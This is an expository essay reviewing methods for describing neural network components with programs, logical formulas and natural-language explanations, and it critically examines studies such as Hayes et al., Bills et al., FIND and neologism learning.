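A small example shows how the overlap score, Σ min(A, B) / Σ max(A, B) for the head's table A and the program's table B, behaves. Suppose the text is "Lily smiled" and the program puts all the weight on the first token:

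| Row | Head's weights on "Lily" and "smiled" | Program's weights | Sum of the smaller | Sum of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| smiled | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The overlap is 1.7/2.3, or 0.74. Because each row adds up to 1, the overlap depends only on s, the share of the weight that the program puts in the right place, and equals s/(2 − s). Here s is 0.85. An overlap of 0.28 means that 44% of the weight is in the right place, and an overlap of 0.69 means that 82% is.

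The prompt also suggests looking for positional patterns (attending to the previous token, the first token or the token itself), syntactic patterns (attending to the head of a phrase or to modifiers) and mixtures of the two. The programs can call spaCy and NLTK, two libraries for analysing text, and helper functions match spaCy's words to GPT-2's tokens. The instructions do not mention repetition, although an induction head works by looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token. Python can easily test for repetition, so the search could still find a program that does this, but the hints make other programs more likely.

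Hayes and colleagues then had a language model sort the finished programs into six categories. In GPT-2, programs that attend to the first token dominate the early layers, and syntactic programs are more common in the middle. Both kinds of pattern were among the hints in the prompt, so repeating the search with different hints, or without spaCy, would show how much of this result comes from GPT-2. The libraries also affect what counts as a simple explanation. SpaCy's parser is usually a trained neural network, so a program that calls it can look short while relying on a second network that nobody has explained.

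### Checking the averages

Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the library for about $150, or nine cents per head. The final set has one program for each of the 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. The average overlaps are as follows:

| Model | Heads | Program written for the head | Best program (appendix) | Best program (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
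| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | not reported | not reported | 0.79 |

The averages in the main text and the appendix differ by 0.08 for GPT-2 and 0.07 for TinyLlama, and Hayes and colleagues don't explain why. According to the main text, choosing the best program instead of the intended one raises the average by 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.39 for TinyLlama. These gains match the differences between the appendix's figures, so the appendix's lower averages fit the rest of the paper better.

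When tested on the TinyLlama heads they were written for, the language model's programs place less than half of the attention weight correctly on average. For 99.9% of TinyLlama's heads, and nearly all of GPT-2's, the best-fitting program was written for a different head. Sharing programs between heads makes up for much of the shortfall, because a program that describes one head poorly can describe another well. More attempts per head would probably help too.

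Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because heads in larger models have narrower roles. The number of candidate programs could also contribute. If each model has its own library, as their description of the experiment suggests, a head in GPT-2 is matched with the best of 144 programs and a head in TinyLlama with the best of 704. The intended programs, which don't have this advantage, fit TinyLlama worse than GPT-2. The appendix also describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate compared with the high-confidence matches in GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 0.79 for Llama-3B and 0.69 for GPT-2.

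The method did worst on BERT, which can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Most of its heads had low scores. Hayes and colleagues think BERT's attention patterns are more complex and need more varied programs. They may be right, but a low score after two or three attempts per head is weak evidence that the head's pattern is complex.

### Heads that attend to the first token

A very simple program can have a high overlap. If a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token, a program that always attends to the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, which is TinyLlama's average in the appendix. That program leaves out the other 20%, which may be the only part that depends on the text's content.

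Hayes and colleagues report that programs attending mainly to the first token fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads well, and that many high-scoring programs are not particularly complex. They think the heads they replaced first are largely attention sinks, which put most of their attention weight on one token and contribute little, so replacing them is a weak test of the programs.

Hayes and colleagues also tried giving each head a program from the wrong category. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads, so the test distinguishes good programs from bad ones. But replacing a head with a bad program did far more damage than deleting it, so deletion is the stricter comparison. The categories also overlap more than intended, since they failed the researchers' own check that programs from different categories produce clearly different tables.

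### Measuring what a language model misses

Researchers can't list every Python program that Claude Sonnet 4 could have written but didn't, but they can do something close to this in a smaller language. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that reproduce the wrong answers people and language models give to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. LeGris and colleagues started from a correct program in a domain-specific language made for ARC, asked a language model to change a few lines, and kept a changed program only if its output matched the wrong answer exactly.

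This method reproduced 52.5% of people's wrong answers on the puzzles for which a person had written the correct program. Trying every possible change to a single line, over 16 million changes, reproduced 25.8%. With 15 samples per answer, the language model found 89% of the matching programs that the exhaustive search had found. It did better overall because it could change several lines at once, which allows too many combinations to search exhaustively.

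The programs reproduced between 51.5% (Qwen3.5-27B) and 62.8% (GPT-OSS-120B with little reasoning) of the language models' errors. One published program, from the human data, selects the rightmost shape instead of the least common one. Choosing the rightmost shape fits the puzzle's first two examples but fails on the third.

The programs for errors were shorter than the correct ones, which suggests that people and language models both simplify. The procedure itself could also shorten programs, because it removes any line that no longer affects the output, so LeGris and colleagues ran it on correct answers as a control. The resulting programs were 5.2% shorter than the originals, compared with 19.1% for people's errors, so the procedure accounts for only about a quarter of the shortening. Programs for language models' errors were between 11.9% and 29.3% shorter than the control programs.

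The control cannot correct for errors that the search cannot express. LeGris and colleagues' procedure never adds lines, so a solver who went wrong by making the rule too complicated would probably end up among the 40–50% of errors that no program reproduced. The simplification may therefore hold only for the errors that programs did reproduce. They also say that a matching program does not show how the solver arrived at the rule, and they found a median of two different programs for each human error.

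Another study suggests that language models do sometimes overcomplicate. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o inputs and outputs from hidden list programs, formal languages and an economic formula, and asked it to infer the rule. They compared it with Bayesian inference over a set of hypotheses designed for each task. GPT-4o started ahead on programs and languages, probably because of its prior knowledge, but it stopped improving after about ten observations, while the Bayesian method kept improving up to 100. People examined 20 of GPT-4o's failures on each task and found that 17 on programs were overcomplicated, while 16 on the formula overlooked some of the data.

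The comparison favours the Bayesian method, which started with a suitable hypothesis space, and GPT-4o is now an old model. For mechanism extraction, the more useful result is that GPT-4o kept improving when it could choose its own inputs and see the outputs. A second run that received the same inputs and outputs as a finished list did worse. Researchers can run a trained network on any input, so they could let the language model choose the inputs. Hayes and colleagues' method shows the language model where its program failed, but doesn't let it choose new sentences to test an idea.

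Language models' guesses also resemble people's. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) finds that a model using only five proposals from a neural network predicts how accurately people learn 250 list-processing rules far better than a search through up to 500,000 programs in a custom language. This resemblance is useful for modelling people, but it's a reason for concern when a network uses an algorithm no person would think of, because the proposals rely on the same entrenched concepts that Goodman's riddle is about.

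*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to generate programs that predict how people and language models play games. The researchers compared the simplest of the best programs for each player, and concluded that strong language models do better because they keep more complex models of their opponents. This comparison depends on the search describing both kinds of player equally well. If it found compact programs more easily for one kind, that kind would look simpler.

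### Recalled answers

A language model can also propose the right formula because the formula was in its training data, which makes results such as LaSR's on the equations in Feynman's lectures hard to judge. *LLM-SR* (2024) reports that, given only a description of the physical situation, the language model Mixtral could predict the Feynman equations much better than newly made ones, which suggests that it had memorised many of them.

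An overlapping team built a benchmark to make recall less useful. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, collected 239 problems of two kinds:

- **Rearranged equations (111 problems).** They solved a known equation for a different variable. For example, rearranging the law of gravitation to give the distance turns F = G·m₁·m₂/r² into r = √(G·m₁·m₂/F). The physics is the same, but the formula is less familiar.
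- **Equations with invented terms (128 problems).** They combined standard terms with unusual ones, such as k·A²/(1 + β·A⁴) in the equation for a chemical reaction.

They also asked the language models for a formula without showing them any data, to measure how much the models can get from the description alone. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini on the 111 rearranged equations. "Accurate" means the formula was within 10% of the true value at every test point.

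| Method | Correct form | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| No data | 8 | 7 |
| SGA | 11 | 9 |
| LaSR | 7 | 56 |
| LLM-SR | 35 | 44 |

Like LaSR, SGA and LLM-SR use a language model to propose formulas, which they test against data. LLM-SR found the correct form for 35 problems (31.5%), the best result with any of the three language models tested. LaSR's formulas were accurate for half of the problems but had the correct form for only seven, one fewer than the language model found without data. Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a formula has the right form, even when a language model proposed it. The correct form was also harder to find for the rearranged equations than for original Feynman equations of the same length, which suggests that familiarity helped with the originals.

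The benchmark is an imperfect control. Shojaee and colleagues removed rearranged equations that a language model could solve without data, but GPT-4o-mini still solved eight. For the second group, GPT-4o wrote the unusual terms and judged whether they were new, and two experts checked that the equations were plausible. Terms that GPT-4o can invent may be easier for a related model to guess than terms from elsewhere. According to *A-SR* (2026), a rearranged equation can also keep recognisable pieces of the original, and the problem description can give hints. The language models in the table are from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

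Recall matters less when researchers test every proposal against the network, because a memorised program that does not fit gets a low score. The language model's bias toward familiar programs can still decide between programs that fit equally well, and it can leave out a mechanism that no textbook describes. Benchmarks built from familiar problems will underestimate these omissions, because the language model has probably seen the right answer to each problem.

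### Reading weights directly

A language model can also propose a description from a network's weights, without seeing its outputs. Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text. Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5 in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, asking what each network was trained to do. The answers were mostly names of tasks, not programs, but they show how the same bias works when the evidence is harder to read.

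Kundu trained four networks on four standard control problems, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. To hide the task, he padded every network to eight inputs and four outputs, which happened to be the shape of the landing task, LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu instead padded the networks to ten inputs and five outputs, 21 of 28 answers wrongly named another benchmark with that shape. Only the other seven mentioned padding or unused inputs, and all seven were correct.

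The same thing happened with three small language models trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Claude got only the middle layers and answered "English" all 15 times. It had itself found that the Python model used many more distinct characters than the other two, which was evidence against that answer.

Claude did much better at finding attention heads that copy. It named the main induction head in all 15 attempts, and every head it named had a higher measured copying score than every head it left out. Here too it relied on something it had learned, since its calculations follow a published method for analysing attention heads. But it applied that method to the network's weights, so its answer depended on the network, whereas its guesses about the training data came from its expectations.

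Kundu's repair experiment shows a different risk. He gave Claude the weights of a LunarLander network that hovered and never landed. Claude correctly diagnosed that the network holds its vertical speed near zero and almost ignores its height. Then, in all five attempts, it switched off the learned units and rebuilt the landing controller that comes with the simulator. The best repair landed between the flags in 85.6% of episodes, but it would be wrong as a description of the original network, which never lands.

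Causal replacement can mislead if it measures only how well the altered model does its task. An algorithm recalled by the proposing language model may do the task as well as the network, or better, by a different method. Hayes and colleagues measured perplexity and benchmark accuracy, which have this weakness. Checking whether the altered model makes the same predictions as the original, including the same mistakes, would be a stricter test.

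Kundu's controls could also be applied to attention heads. He included ten untrained networks, and Claude identified all of them as untrained. Hayes and colleagues could ask for programs for the heads of an untrained transformer and compare the scores. Kundu also shuffled the order of the hidden units, which leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, but he found this control close to trivial for Claude. The prompt used by Hayes and colleagues names the model and the head, such as "L0H1 of GPT2-small", and researchers have published many descriptions of GPT-2's heads. Omitting or falsifying the name would show whether the language model's first draft depends on the attention weights or on published descriptions in its training data.

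## Stating hypotheses in natural language or in formal language

A language model can state a hypothesis about part of a network as an English sentence instead of a program. English has words for far more concepts than any operator library does. But English has no fixed rules for what a phrase covers, so a reader has to interpret the sentence before testing it.

### One hypothesis in three forms

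Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, quote an explanation that GPT-4 wrote for a neuron in GPT-2 XL: "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". The same idea could be a logical formula over labels that people have given to every token, such as *period AND NOT abbreviation*. It could also be a Python function:

```
def fires(tokens, i):
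    return tokens[i] == "."
```

The table shows what each version implies for five tokens. It assumes that annotators gave the label "period" to every dot and the label "abbreviation" to the dots in "Dr." and "Inc."

| Token | Sentence | Formula | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The period in "She left." | fires | fires | fires |
| The question mark in "Did she leave?" | unclear | silent | silent |
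| The period in "Dr. Lee left" | silent | silent | fires |
| The decimal point in "3.5 kg" | silent | fires | fires |
| The period in "She works at Acme Inc." | fires | silent | fires |

The sentence, the formula and the function agree only on the first token. The sentence doesn't settle whether the neuron responds to the question mark, because "specifically" can either limit the claim to periods or just name the most common case. The formula and the function always give a prediction, though it may be wrong. Researchers can test each disagreement by running the network on an input such as "Dr. Lee left" and rejecting the versions that got the neuron's response wrong.

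The function runs on any text. The formula needs labelled text or a classifier that assigns the labels, and the sentence needs a person or a language model to read it. Causal replacement requires a number at every token, not just a yes or no, so even the function would have to specify how strongly the neuron fires. Hayes and colleagues prefer programs partly because nobody can put a sentence directly into a network. A language model could read the sentence and supply the numbers, but that model would then be part of the description.

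### Scoring sentences by simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scored sentences with a reader of this kind, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees pieces of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 sees the explanation without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
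3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, so a perfect simulation scores 1.

OpenAI researchers applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. They also warned that some neurons may respond to concepts that people have no words for. Explanations have since become much cheaper to write, which makes checking them the harder problem. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

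A high simulation score is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Huang, Geiger and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The score is computed on ten texts, the five that activate the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%, so this partly wrong explanation would nearly always get a perfect score.

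### Testing sentences on chosen inputs

Huang, Geiger and colleagues therefore chose inputs that could prove an explanation wrong. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, and built two sets of sentences for each:

- To test whether the neuron fires wherever the explanation applies, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put each one in a sentence.
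- To test whether the neuron fires only there, they searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covers them.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the passages that activated the neurons. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentions no day.

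The explanations do contain information. On a measure that combines the two percentages, they scored 0.56 when matched with their own neurons and zero when matched with random ones. The test is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero as firing, while the simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. The combined measure had almost no correlation with the simulation score (−0.1), but all 300 explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

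Huang, Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons for the concepts in their explanations, which included numbers, verbs, times and places. Suppose a group of neurons is explained as representing years. Researchers can record the group's activations while the model reads "The year after 2000 is", and insert them while it reads "The year after 2023 is". If the explanation is right, the answer should become 2001. In most of the tests, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations correlated with the concept changed it much more often, but it took hundreds of them. The explanations were therefore poor guides to which neurons matter. But no single neuron could change an answer, so even a perfect explanation of one neuron might not have predicted the model's behaviour.

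### Functions with known descriptions

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real neuron. To get around this, Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built over 2,000 functions whose descriptions they knew, and asked language models to work out what each one does. The model could run a function on any input before answering. GPT-4 was the best of the four models they tested:

| Functions | Form of the answer | GPT-4's success |
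|---|---|---|
| Numeric, such as a sine wave | Python | 33% |
| Text editing, such as reversing a word | Python | 23% |
| Text editing, such as reversing a word | English | 82% |
| Concepts, such as road transport | English | 56% |
| Relations, such as country to capital | English | 78% |

These results are too old to show what current models can do. On the same text-editing functions, Python code scored 23% and English descriptions scored 82%, partly because the English test was easier. The code had to produce exactly the right text, while the description only had to help another language model pick the function's real behaviour out of three options, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. "Reverses the word and changes a letter" could pass that test without saying which letter changes, whereas code has to specify it.

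The English descriptions also tended to leave out exceptions. Some functions behaved differently on part of their inputs, such as one that gives a country's capital unless the country is in South America, and GPT-4 could miss the difference.

GPT-4's success rate on concepts rose from 56% to 89% when it received a list of examples as well as choosing its own inputs. Without the list, it started with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to arachnids. On relations, its success rate was 74% with a fixed list alone and 92% with a list followed by experiments. Letting a language model choose its inputs, which helped GPT-4o in the tests by Geng and colleagues, thus works best when the model starts from inputs that activate the component.

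The concept functions are not fully defined either, even though the benchmark has known answers. Each one is a phrase, and Schwettmann and colleagues used another language model, Vicuna-13B, to score how closely a word is associated with it, so the phrase's meaning depends partly on Vicuna. For "road transport", Vicuna gave 0.98 to "car", 0.41 to "bicycle" and 0.13 to "train". GPT-4 described this function as selective for ground transportation vehicles, which most people would take to include trains.

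### Formulas over labelled concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, stated hypotheses as logical formulas instead of in English. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes in photographs. Their search could use AND, OR and NOT to join 1,105 concepts (scenes, objects, parts and colours). People had labelled these concepts pixel by pixel in a set of images. A neuron counted as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest. The score was the same overlap measure that Hayes and colleagues used, but computed on image areas instead of attention weights.

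If each new concept can join a formula with AND, OR or AND NOT, there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula of three concepts. Mu and Andreas kept only the ten best formulas at each length and extended those, so each extra concept required about 33,000 trials. This search can miss a good formula if its parts fit badly on their own. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) includes a faster version of this search that estimates each formula's score and skips those that cannot be among the best.

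The average score was 0.059 with a single concept and 0.099 with up to ten, after which longer formulas added little. If a neuron and its formula covered equal areas, a score of 0.099 would mean that only 18% of each area overlapped the other. Longer formulas still corrected some mistakes. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", but a formula of ten concepts included tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts and excluded football fields. The neuron seems to detect sports fields in general, a concept that takes two words in English but most of the length limit in the formal language.

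Another neuron's formula was *cradle OR autobus OR fire escape*. Mu and Andreas looked at the images and concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails, which are not on the list of concepts. Someone who saw only the formula might have counted this neuron among the 31% of inspected neurons that respond to unrelated things. That percentage therefore depends on the list and on how well the researchers could guess what was missing from it.

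Whether interpretable neurons go with higher accuracy also depends on the concepts used to interpret them. In the image network, accuracy was higher on inputs that activated neurons with high-scoring formulas (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas repeated the analysis on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using common words, parts of speech and the overlap between the sentences as concepts. The correlation there was −0.60. They explain that rules about single words are too simple for this task, so a neuron that closely matches such a rule is probably relying on a shortcut.

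### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, wrote rules for the features that sparse autoencoders find in the outputs of attention heads. They calculated two scores from the weights of each head in GPT-2 small. One measures how strongly a feature of the current token draws attention to a feature of an earlier token. The other measures how much the earlier feature raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. Combinations of these scores give three kinds of rule:

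- **Skip-gram rules.** The output feature is active when a certain token follows another, with anything in between, such as "then" after "If".
- **Absence rules.** An earlier token attracts attention and lowers the output feature. One feature is active on "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" has appeared.
- **Counting rules.** The output depends on how often something has appeared. One feature tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

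For each feature, they ranked 10,000 pairs of current and earlier features and predicted that the output feature would be active if any of the top pairs was present. They report that a majority of the features can each be described well with about 100 skip-gram rules, with worse results in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since it compared the 100 texts with the highest activations to 100 texts with none and left out weak activations. The rules consist of tokens only in the first layer. In later layers they refer to other features, which need descriptions of their own.

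Absence rules are the best argument for this approach. The texts that most activate the "://" feature don't contain "twitter", so someone describing the feature from those texts would have no reason to mention that word. Friedman and colleagues found that between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain the distracting feature. When they added a distracting token to the start of a text, the output feature became less active, and adding more copies lowered its activation further. It's less clear how common absence rules are, because the paper's figures range from over a quarter of first-layer features to a majority of skip-gram features.

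### Undefined terms

Sentences can express concepts such as "vertical rails" and "sports fields" without added primitives, but their length doesn't include the knowledge the reader needs to interpret them. "Road transport" can be two words long only because a model with 13 billion weights is used to determine whether it covers bicycles. The reader also has to resolve vague wording. More than 30% of the explanations that Bills and colleagues published contain the phrase "related to". One explanation, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover pizza ingredients, Italian food or both.

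Code can have the same problem within a single function. Suppose a program for an attention head calls a function `is_name(token)`. The rest of the program is exact, but its output depends on how someone wrote `is_name`. If it checks a list of first names, it will count "Rose" and "May" as names even when they mean a flower and a month. Mu and Andreas's formulas for sentences had a similar primitive, which matched a word or any of its five nearest neighbours in a published set of word vectors.

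Everyone who runs `is_name` gets the same answer, so a test can expose a bad definition. Researchers could get this advantage for a sentence by always using the same language model and prompt to interpret it, as Schwettmann and colleagues did with Vicuna. But the explanation would then hold only for that model and prompt, and a person could understand the sentence differently.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues suggest that a restricted form of English might avoid some of the ambiguity. But people would need training to read it correctly, so the researchers think a programming language may be the better choice.

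### Comparing networks without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid the choice of language by testing whether two networks use the same algorithm without stating what it is. For each network, they make variants by altering components that do not matter for the task. They then check whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Activations are close if a linear transformation can turn one set into the other with little error. If both networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is

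1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times that a network's own variant was closer, added up over both networks. If the variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. If it is closer half the time, s is n and the score is 1.

They tested the method on six algorithms, written in RASP, that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once. Four are based on sorting and two on counting, and they made 100 variants of each. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found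 that the two families use different circuits for this task. If the method is reliable, researchers could interpret a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion.

The method still depends on some choices that would otherwise come with the language. Because it allows any linear transformation, it does not count mixed coordinates, such as those in the Lorenz network, as a difference between algorithms. Sun and Toneva also say that the comparison makes sense only at a chosen level of detail, because a definition without one has absurd consequences. The scores are hard to interpret as absolute numbers. GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction scored 0.48 against its own method for naming parts of speech, above the average for the sorting algorithms. Part of that similarity may come from using the same network for both tasks.

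### Inventing words for a network's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers need new words. They assume that people and networks have different concepts, so a familiar word for a network's concept misleads people, and an accurate description in familiar words may be very long. As evidence that such concepts exist, they cite researchers who found new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught them to four top grandmasters. A new word would make such a concept short to state, just as "grue" is short in a language that has the word.

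Their method adds a token to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The training data are prompts that contain the new word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. In one test, Google's model Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 attempts. A word trained to mean "diverse" made its guesses much more varied. They trained another word on the responses that Gemma rated highest and lowest. On average, Gemma rated its responses that were "extremely good" in this new sense 3.8 out of 5, and those that were "extremely not good", many of which were refusals, 3.2.

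Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked Gemma what its new words meant. They checked the answers by putting Gemma's description or synonym into the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how far each one moved Gemma from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training data, where 100% is a full match:

| Behaviour | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
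|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A description in ordinary English usually worked almost as well as the new word, while a single English word usually did not. This result supports a weaker claim than the one in the earlier paper's title. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept at enough length, but they argue that nobody could talk easily about houses if they had to define one every time. Their case for new words resembles the case for library learning, because new words and learned libraries both shorten descriptions. The experiment doesn't test the harder case of behaviours that people have no words for, since people already have words for all seven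 behaviours it used.

They also answer the objection that the concepts of people and networks will converge as models improve. They expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, and point out that people still cannot see why adversarial examples work. A widening gap is plausible for games such as chess, but they do not measure whether it is happening in language models.

A more practical problem is that people can't tell what a trained word means from the word alone. They have to learn its meaning from examples or from the model's description, which also has to be interpreted. One of Gemma's synonyms for the word that produced one-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would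 guess that "lack" means "brief". In simulation scoring, GPT-4 both writes the explanation and reads it, so a word that GPT-4 understands differently from people could produce a high score and still mislead them.

Experiments in *Concept Tokens* (2026) suggest that a new word is better at selecting a concept that a model already has than at storing a new one. The model answered accurately when given a learned token for the Eiffel Tower, which it already knew about. With a token for an invented tower in Montevideo, it got the general theme but made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the training text.

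An interpretability researcher would want the new word to select a concept, but training only requires it to produce the preferred responses, and many embeddings may do that. To use the word in an account of a network's algorithm, researchers would have to find the activations it produces and show that the network also relies on them when the word is absent.
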